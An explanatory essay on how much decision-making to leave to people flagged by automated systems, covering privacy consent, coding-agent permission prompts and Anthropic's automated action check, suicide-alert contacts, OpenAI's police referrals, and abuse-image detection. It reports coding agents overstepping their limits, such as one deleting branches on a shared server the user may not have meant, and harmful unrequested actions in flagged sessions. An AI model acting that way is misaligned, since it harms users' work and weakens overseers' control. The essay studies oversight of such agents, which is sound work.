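Time and money are harder to provide through good design. Lin points out that many adults have no regular source of care. For them, "see your doctor" may mean a bill or a day's lost wages, and ignoring the notice may be all they can afford. Backend review would not help them either if it ended with the same advice. The EQUAL patients were better off because the service that found the problem also phoned them and arranged treatment.

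### When a choice becomes a burden

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, makes a broader objection in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Laws commonly give people rights over their data and let them accept or refuse each use, an approach he calls privacy self-management. He argues that this doesn't give people meaningful control, even if they are well informed and rational. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each separately. Harm often arises later, when someone combines pieces of data that seemed harmless on their own, so people who judge one request at a time can't see the total effect.

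If 50 AI services each send a cardholder a false alarm about once every 100 days, as the bank in the example does, she gets one every two days, though each operator can truthfully say that its own message takes only a few seconds. People who receive many prompts tend to approve them without much thought. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* summarises Solove's view that it can be perfectly rational for people to fail at managing their privacy, because the task never ends.

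His argument about later harms fits a customer who lets an app share her location, since she can't know what someone will infer from it in five years. It applies less well to a customer confirming a payment, who knows the amount and the immediate result. She may still be wrong about the recipient, as when a fraudster is coaching her.

Giving someone a decision can also make her responsible for the outcome. When a bank cites a deceived customer's approval as a reason not to refund her, she becomes a moral crumple zone, like the employees Elish described, but she bears the loss as well as the blame and has no employee's training or pay. The bank has the records of the receiving account and experience of thousands of similar frauds.

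Solove doesn't conclude that organisations should decide for everyone, because paternalistic rules deny people the freedom to choose even more directly than meaningless consent does. He calls this a dilemma and proposes that people manage their privacy only selectively, with firmer rules on how organisations use data later. In a more recent article, quoted in Schneier (2024), *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*, he argues that consent should give organisations less legitimacy and that the law should impose duties on those who rely on it. A bank could follow the same principle by asking the customer about a payment and still bearing part of the loss if a fraudster coached her answer. The bank would then have a financial reason to examine the receiving account as well.

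### Defaults and wording

The operator also influences the outcome by deciding how to ask and what happens if nobody replies. Suppose 10% of cardholders in the example don't see the bank's text in time, leaving about 100 honest payments and nine frauds unanswered. If the bank holds payments until the customer confirms, it blocks all of them, and the honest customers lose 100 units. If it lets payments through unless the customer objects, the frauds cost 90 units. The losses are similar in size but fall on different people, and the bank has chosen between them without any cardholder making a decision.

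The wording of notices has a similar effect. Apple ran eight studies of how people used the high-blood-pressure feature, partly to decide how to word its notices. The setup screens remind users that not everyone with hypertension will get a notice, but a wearer may have forgotten this a year later. The Utah and Pennsylvania researchers worry that people who receive no notice will feel reassured and skip a proper blood pressure check. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee complains that Apple's paper doesn't report whether participants sought medical care, so the paper gives no evidence of how well the wording works in practice.

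A recommendation on a backend reviewer's screen influences her too, as the MIT Solve experiment showed, so steering is no reason to prefer her judgment. Because wording and defaults can steer people, operators have reason to test different versions against actual outcomes. A bank could vary its question at random and compare how much fraud each version stops.

### When she is the better judge

The evidence supports leaving the decision to the person affected under these conditions:

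- She knows the answer or can find it out cheaply. A cardholder remembers her purchases, and a watch wearer can check her blood pressure with a cuff. Silent atrial fibrillation needs an ECG and someone to read it, so in EQUAL the nurses' review came first.
- Nobody is deceiving her about the facts that matter. Coached fraud fails this condition, and the bank's information about the receiving account may then be more useful than her answer.
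- The right choice depends on her own circumstances. A wrongful block that hardly bothers a customer at home could strand a traveller, even if the probability of fraud is the same.
- The consequences fall mainly on her, or the operator has allowed for the costs to others. ECG monitoring after a watch notice uses staff and equipment that other patients need.
- She has the time and means to act. A notice that says "see your doctor" gives little choice to someone without one, and 50 services that each ask for a few seconds can together ask for too much.
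- Doing nothing is reasonably safe. A missed text shouldn't let a large fraud through, and an older wearer shouldn't skip her blood pressure check because her watch has stayed silent.

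## Why do people approve almost everything they are asked to approve?

When a bank texts a cardholder about a suspicious payment, she can answer from memory, and she may get such a text only a few times a year. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, prompts its user far more often. As it works, it edits files, runs commands and fetches material from the internet, often on the user's own computer. Many agents stop before such a step and wait for the user to click "approve". Each of these permission prompts is a gate at the point of action, and the user is often the one who will lose her work if something goes wrong.

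### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, approve 93% of its prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude Code sets out a plan for a whole task and asks for approval before starting, users reject 39% of the plans.

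Many users turn off some or all of the agent's approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

If 3% of commands are unwanted, a perfectly attentive user approves the other 97%, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Asking people what they do and testing them provides better evidence.

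Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people were reporting their own lapses. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

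### One dangerous command

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

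Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier that judges an agent's actions before they run, was also given the commands and blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's figures for the cases where the testers and the check disagreed let us calculate the remaining counts.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
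| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone considering using both the check and human approval. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Adding the testers after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Like the fraud analyst whose mistakes coincide with the model's, the testers missed most of the same commands that the check missed.

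The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but the comparison is reliable only if the vendor randomized when the command appeared, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. Fatigue within the session also explains the smaller part of the failure, since testers were already approving about five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

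### Vigilance and judgement

The company that ran this study sells the product the result favours. Its testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompts. But he noted that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

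A single, obviously dangerous prompt tests whether somebody notices the danger, but many real decisions also need judgement. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Nobody could tell whether the command was acceptable without knowing what he wanted.

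The automated check is weaker at this. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, some of which came to light because an employee had refused the action. The check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

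Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval on.

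In an independent experiment, people were much more willing to refuse approval requests than Claude Code users are. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks. They approved about 73% of all prompts, compared with 97% in Claude Code.

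Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and nearly four in ten concerned something the user hadn't asked for. A session lasted about 11 minutes. Prompts for coding agents are often much harder to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files (some reports fall under both). Looking at a prompt for longer does little to help a user who can't work out what the command does.

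Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment probably weren't mistakes. In the same group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem to have been deciding which actions they would tolerate, which is the purpose of a permission prompt.

### Habituation

People were clicking through web browser warnings long before coding agents asked for their approval. A browser warns a visitor that a site may not be secure, but she wants to see the page, so she clicks past the warning and notices no harm. She reads less of the next warning, and after enough repetitions she clicks as soon as she recognises the box. Psychologists call this fading response to a repeated signal habituation. It is hard to unlearn because clicking lets her see the page at once, while harm is rare and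 may never be traced back to the click.

The way a warning looks and reads affects how people respond to it, according to research cited by Salerno and colleagues that includes *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's large 2013 field study of browser warnings. Designers can therefore influence habituation to some extent by changing what a warning contains or how often it appears.

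A browser shows a warning when it has found something wrong, but an agent that asks before every command shows the same kind of permission prompt whether or not anything is wrong, so the prompt is no evidence of danger. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 50 five-day weeks, she sees roughly 50,000 prompts, 50 of them for dangerous commands. If she is as vigilant as Anthropic's testers, she stops about seven of those commands and approves 43. The students who kept checking alarms had far more reason to look, because 10% of their alarms were true, compared with 0.1% of her prompts.

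Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowledge seems unlikely to cause carelessness, so heavy users may hear about more problems in ways those measures don't capture.

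Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without a close look. The survey can't show that reading diffs made them careful, but a diff does give them specific changes to check.

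### Taking the question away

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most of the prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

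The check now screens the agent's actions, and the agent carries on unless the user interrupts it. Claude Code still goes back to asking for her approval when the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users let more actions run automatically than newcomers did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Evidently, some people had already moved from approving every step to watching for trouble before the default changed.

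Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that someone who no longer reviews ordinary actions can still review dangerous ones well.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that assumption is wrong. They observe that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. That person must be attentive, understand what the agent is doing and have enough skill in the task to recognise a mistake. The more the agent can do, the less she practises that skill, and the less prepared she is for the rare case in which she has to step in. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge described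 the same pattern in industrial automation in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

Approvals can also create a feedback loop, because developers often use them to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next user less likely to look closely. Salerno and colleagues give a related warning about tools that learn a user's preferences from her past decisions, since a long run of approvals may show only that she was in a hurry.

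Reviewers' attention can fade within an afternoon and their skill over months or years, but the evidence for the two is unequal. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits fading attention. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into students' critical thinking, essay writing with language models and older forms of automation. They don't measure whether people who supervise coding agents become worse at it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is weak evidence against a loss of skill because people whose judgement had eroded might be expected to interrupt less. However, experienced users also had more unapproved actions to interrupt.

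Blaming "oversight" for lost skill may also be a mistake. A developer who stops writing code will lose practice whether she approves 200 prompts a day or none, so changing the number of prompts won't restore her skill.

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups:

- Friction at important moments, such as having the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or asking what evidence would change her mind.
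- Better choice of decisions, with firm limits on what the agent may do alone, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and related actions bundled into one review.
- Monitoring of the oversight itself, for example by tracking review times and refusals or by planting known errors to see whether the user catches them.
- Training, including regular work on the task without AI.
- Breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts.
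- Roles that give oversight to people with the right expertise, who gain nothing from approving and have no output targets that punish scrutiny.

An employer could adopt all of these measures, but a freelance developer working alone with an agent has no one to share shifts with, and she always benefits when her task is finished. The advice to separate the overseer from the beneficiary is a reason to prefer backend review. A backend reviewer isn't tempted to approve a project because it is her own, but she doesn't know first-hand what the user wanted.

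One of the more practical ideas is to plant errors. If an employer slipped one harmless imitation of a dangerous command into every 100 prompts, the developer in the example would see about two imitations a day, compared with one real dangerous command a week, and would learn how often she missed them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that any such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could later use to judge someone's performance. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

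They expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they unfold. They also reply that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because these tools use up attention that is already short. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports this second reply, since 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or too much information.

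### Fewer and larger decisions

If attention is limited, an operator can spend it on fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers 500. The routine questions in the second use up attention that is needed for the dangerous one, though most people would call that safeguard safer. Someone with half an hour a day for the job can give each question six minutes if there are five, but less than four seconds if there are 500.

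When people are asked less often, each question can also take more effort to answer. Questions that take ten seconds each add 33 minutes to a day with 200 prompts, but less than a minute to a day with five decisions.

Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough on its own. In a second group of 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, seven of which were overreach. A much higher share of this group's prompts therefore deserved refusal, and people spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight seconds in the first group, which was asked about all 18 actions. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group's 59.6%, a difference that may be due to chance. Fewer prompts may not have helped because even 18 were too few to tire anyone.

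The largest decision a user can make is a standing rule. A third group of 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Having set any rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan also recruited part of this group later and without random assignment. Rules set in advance save attention only if people are willing to choose "allow" or "never".

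Large decisions are also harder to make well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spread over many files. The agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes planning with the agent as one form of oversight and lists developers' shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that code is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews on developers' habit of treating a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. An error near the start of a long task can spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result.

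The best number of questions is therefore somewhere between one and several hundred, and their subject matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted an agent to stop before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. Asking about ambiguous instructions makes good use of the person at the point of action, since only she knows what she meant. She is less useful for checking whether a long command is technically safe, which software can often judge better. When a mistake is easy to undo, missing it does less harm, so by the threshold rule the agent needs to ask less often. Willison prefers to go further and keep agents away from data and tools that they could do harm with, so that less depends on anyone's answer.

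### What rejected plans can prove

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, so they can still say no. The size of plans could account for the whole gap, even if users judge plans no more carefully than prompts. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, at random, and rejects any plan that contains a step she objects to, she will reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97^16) while paying no more attention to each step than she would in a prompt.

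Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a prompt. A user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler design or having just thought of something better. Once she has rejected the plans she dislikes, she should find less to refuse in the commands that follow, so careful planning would itself lower the rejection rate for prompts. Users who ask for plans may also already be more careful.

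Anthropic's own method could settle much of this. While developers worked on projects they cared about, a researcher could plant the same harmful step in a plan for a random half of them and in a permission prompt for the other half. Counting the harmless steps each half rejected would be as important as counting the harmful ones it stopped, since people who refuse 39% of everything will stop some harmful steps by chance.

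## Who should decide when a flag brings in someone else?

A developer can judge a coding agent's plan because she knows what she wanted. But some flags concern people who can't safely decide alone. A woman who tells a chatbot that she wants to die may be unable to judge what help she needs, and a man who may be planning a murder can't be trusted to decide whether the police should investigate him. The operator then has to consider telling someone else, such as a relative or the police. A false alarm permanently exposes private information and may send officers to the person's home.

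### A contact chosen in advance

In May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began offering adult users a feature called Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The user names one adult she trusts, such as a friend or a sister, who has a week to accept the role.
2. Software monitors her conversations for signs that she may be seriously considering harming herself. If it raises a flag, she sees a message warning her that OpenAI may notify her contact. The message urges her to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
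3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think there may be a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, by text message or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.
5. The contact decides what to do.

OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, now mentions only suicide, while the announcement covered self-harm in general. It adds that OpenAI warns the user before sending any conversation to these reviewers. A companion page, *Being someone's trusted contact*, advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide and to call emergency services if the person is in immediate danger. It also says contacts aren't responsible for keeping the person safe.

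| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI may notify anyone, and whom | The user, with the contact's agreement |
| Whether a conversation needs review | Software |
| Whether to reach out before the notice goes | The user |
| Whether to send the notice | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Whether to phone, visit or call emergency services | The contact |

Like Kaiser's deterioration alerts, this puts backend review before a decision at the point of action. But here the user has already made her most important choice, probably on a calmer day, much as psychiatric patients write advance directives about what they want done in a crisis. She can remove her contact in the settings at any time, but neither the announcement nor the help page explains whether doing so after the warning stops a notice already under review. If it does, she keeps a veto when she may be least able to use it well. If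 it doesn't, she has up to an hour or so to prepare but can't stop the notice.

The contact knows things about the user that the reviewers don't. He may know that she is writing a novel about a suicide, or that her brother died last month, and he can ring her. But he hasn't seen the conversation, so he can't tell whether she described a plan for tonight or how she felt last year. The reviewers have read it but can't tell him what she said. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting users choose in advance how much a notice reveals.

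A message that only asks a friend to call can still warrant up to an hour of review. A needless call does little harm, but a false notice also tells the friend something intimate about the user, and after two or three of them he may stop taking them seriously. The delay does less harm than it otherwise would because the user gets her own warning before the review starts. Review can't help someone whose conversation the software never flagged, or someone who never named a contact.

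### No published error rates

Neither the announcement nor the help pages give the number of notices OpenAI sends, the share that are false alarms, or the number of crises its systems miss. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does list other counts, such as 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

The closest outside evidence concerns a related feature that alerts parents when a teenager's conversations suggest acute distress. Full-time OpenAI employees review each flag before a parent is alerted, and they also aim to do this within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, created more than a dozen teen accounts and linked them to parent accounts. Testers spent up to an hour on each, writing explicitly about suicide, self-harm or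 eating disorders. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that none of these accounts produced an alert. Four alerts arrived during wider testing, from accounts with longer conversation histories.

OpenAI replied that alerts start working only three hours after a parent links the accounts. Common Sense Media said that this applied to only some of its accounts. How much we can conclude from the test depends on how many accounts had working alerts. If each conversation had a 22% chance of triggering an alert, 12 working accounts would produce no alerts about 5% of the time, so a result of zero suggests that the true rate is below 22%. If only six accounts were working, the rate could be as high as about 39%, which would still be poor for explicit talk of suicide.

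The test also can't show whether the software missed the conversations or the reviewers dismissed them. Hiring more reviewers would help only in the second case. Alerts also depend on a parent having linked the accounts, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so some teenagers have no such protection.

### Sending the emergency services

Facebook took a more forceful approach to the same problem. From 2017 it used software to look for signs of suicidal intent in posts and live videos, including friends' comments such as "Are you OK?" Trained employees reviewed what the software found. They could show the user information about helplines or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact the local emergency services. Users didn't opt in or choose who would hear about them. Facebook left the European Union out of the programme because of EU privacy law.

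In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. He didn't report how many of them had been in danger. That December, The New York Times described a case in which Facebook had called the police in Ohio about a woman's post. She told the officer who found her that she wasn't suicidal. He still thought she might harm herself, and told her she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody. He may have been right, but once Facebook had called, she could no longer settle the matter by explaining what she had meant.

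Police can reach someone whose friends are asleep, and they can force a door. They also do more harm when the flag is wrong. Suppose failing to help a person in real danger does 100 units of harm, a needless call from a friend does 1, and a needless police visit does 20. Under the threshold rule, notifying the friend is then justified when the probability of real danger is above about 1%, and sending the police only when it is above about 17%. This assumes that the friend and the police are equally likely to save the person, which may not be true late at night. An operator could therefore notify a contact on fairly weak evidence and call the emergency services only when the person has described an immediate plan or nobody can reach her.

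In August 2025 OpenAI said that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a user threatened others, a human reviewer examined the conversation and could report an imminent threat to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already faced a hard case of this kind in June 2025, when its systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Canada, for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company decided against this because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed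 in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*, about a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Police say she shot her mother and stepbrother at home before attacking a school, where a teaching assistant and five children died. About 25 other people were injured.

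The software had found the account eight months earlier. The failure lay with the people who reviewed it and the standard they applied. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister later that month that it would refer the same account to the police under its new rules. It also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. The ban had made her aware of OpenAI's concern, but OpenAI had not alerted the police, who might have acted on it.

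OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the revised process. Trained staff assess each flag against the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They resolve most low-risk cases by dismissing the flag or banning the user, and pass a small number of cases to investigators, who apply structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk before it contacts the police, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls.

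Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised for the failure to alert the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia sued the company over the failure in September.

The reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which of the violent conversations in front of them belonged to a future killer. To be sure of referring that account, OpenAI would have had to refer every account like it. Suppose 2,000 accounts a year contain equally alarming talk and two of their owners go on to attack people. Referring them all would bring 1,998 others to the attention of the police. If the police then stopped one of the two attacks, they would have made about 2,000 inquiries to do it. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, especially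 if most inquiries meant looking up a name rather than sending armed officers. Only OpenAI could replace these invented numbers with real ones.

A records check might have been worthwhile in this case. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026) notes that Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police. The police had that history and OpenAI had the conversations, but nobody saw both. This is the best argument for a lower referral threshold, though a referral might not have prevented the shooting.

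A lower threshold also has drawbacks. OpenAI had defended its caution by citing privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist interviewed in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), expects stricter reporting to catch more innocent people, since any such system involves guessing who is role-playing and who is serious. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. OpenAI would then have less to detect, and those people would get fewer prompts to seek help.

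OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figures for arrests, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no earlier total for comparison. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to including any of these. Like Facebook's 3,500, the figure is a count of interventions and doesn't show how many were needed.

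### Acting before the suspect knows

One referral led to an arrest in Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer had spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Vecherny Bishkek's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, citing the BBC, reports that the man had written of killing the boy by 20 June. Police found a noose and bottles of unidentified substances at his home. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

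His release came 54 days after 20 June, the date he had named. If a reviewer had spent another week on the case, or if OpenAI had first warned him as it warns Trusted Contact users, the police might have come too late. Here the flag concerned a threat to someone else, so a missed case would have affected the child, who couldn't make the decision either.

The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer says he was writing nonsense to a chatbot. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. This is a serious objection because a violent sentence may mean one thing if the man volunteered it and another if he was answering a chatbot's question or continuing a story. Officers, prosecutors and judges can each review the case afresh, but they will make the same mistake if they all see only his half of the conversation. A suspect who has no chance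 to explain himself before an arrest needs the full record soon afterwards.

### Apple's two designs

In August 2021 Apple announced two child safety features that placed the human very differently. The first uses software on the phone to check pictures that a child sends or receives in Messages. If a picture appears to show nudity, the phone blurs it, warns the child and offers help, and the child chooses whether to continue. Apple receives no report. At first parents had to switch the feature on, but since 2023 it has been on by default for children under 13. Apple originally planned to let parents receive a notice if a child of 12 or under went ahead. Critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive parents or reveal a child's sexuality to a hostile family. Apple dropped the notice before releasing the feature in December 2021, leaving children to decide whether to tell an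 adult.

The second design would have compared photos being uploaded to Apple's iCloud storage with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. An employee would then have looked at the matching pictures and, if they were abuse images, closed the account and reported its owner to the American clearinghouse.

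The requirement for 30 matches would have made accidental reports extremely unlikely. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by mistake, the rate Apple assumed when it set the threshold. Someone with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%, the chance of at least two is about 0.5%, and the chance of 30 is negligible. But the threshold also meant that the system would have missed someone with 29 known abuse images, and it would have missed anyone with only new ones.

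Mistakes aren't always independent, though. Within weeks, researchers had produced harmless pictures with identical fingerprints, so a malicious person could have sent a victim 30 of them. Human review would have worked well against this attack because the employee would have seen the pictures, while the software compared only fingerprints.

Human review was a weaker answer to the main objection, that governments might force Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple replied that it would refuse and that its reviewers would notice anything that wasn't child abuse. Critics doubted that a company could refuse if the law required it to comply. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it.

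### A photograph for the doctor

Google's system could also detect abuse images that weren't in any database, but somebody had to judge what each picture meant. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times identified in 2022 only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them. A human reviewer judged them to be abuse images, and Google reported Mark and closed his account.

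Mark appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore his account. The San Francisco police obtained his data from Google with a warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator couldn't reach him by phone or email because he had lost both along with the account. Google still refused to restore it after he had the police report.

The reviewer saw the same picture as the software but lacked the one fact that explained it. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers hadn't noticed a rash or redness, but even a paediatrician might struggle to make a diagnosis from a photograph without a medical history. A second or third reviewer with the same file would probably have made the same mistake. The police got it right because they could see more, including Mark's messages.

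Google could have asked Mark for his side of the story when it closed his account. Asking a suspected abuser for an explanation can put a child at risk or give the suspect time to destroy evidence, but Google had a copy of the evidence, and closing the account alerted Mark anyway. American law required Google to report what it believed were abuse images, but it allowed the company to consider the police's conclusion when deciding whether to restore his email.

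### When the accused has to disprove the flag

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between benefit claims and other records. MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud with no employee involved. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

Michigan later reviewed the findings. Of the about 22,000 that MiDAS had made alone, 93% were wrong, compared with 44% of the about 31,000 with some human involvement. The gap doesn't measure the value of a reviewer, because staff may have received different kinds of cases and "some involvement" could mean anything from a careful inquiry to a few clicks. Even so, a 44% error rate is far too high. If missing a fraud costs the state $1,000 and a false accusation costs an innocent person $5,000, the threshold rule requires a probability of fraud above 83%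 before the agency makes a demand.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, wrongly spread people's annual earnings from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. MiDAS spread earnings in a similar way.

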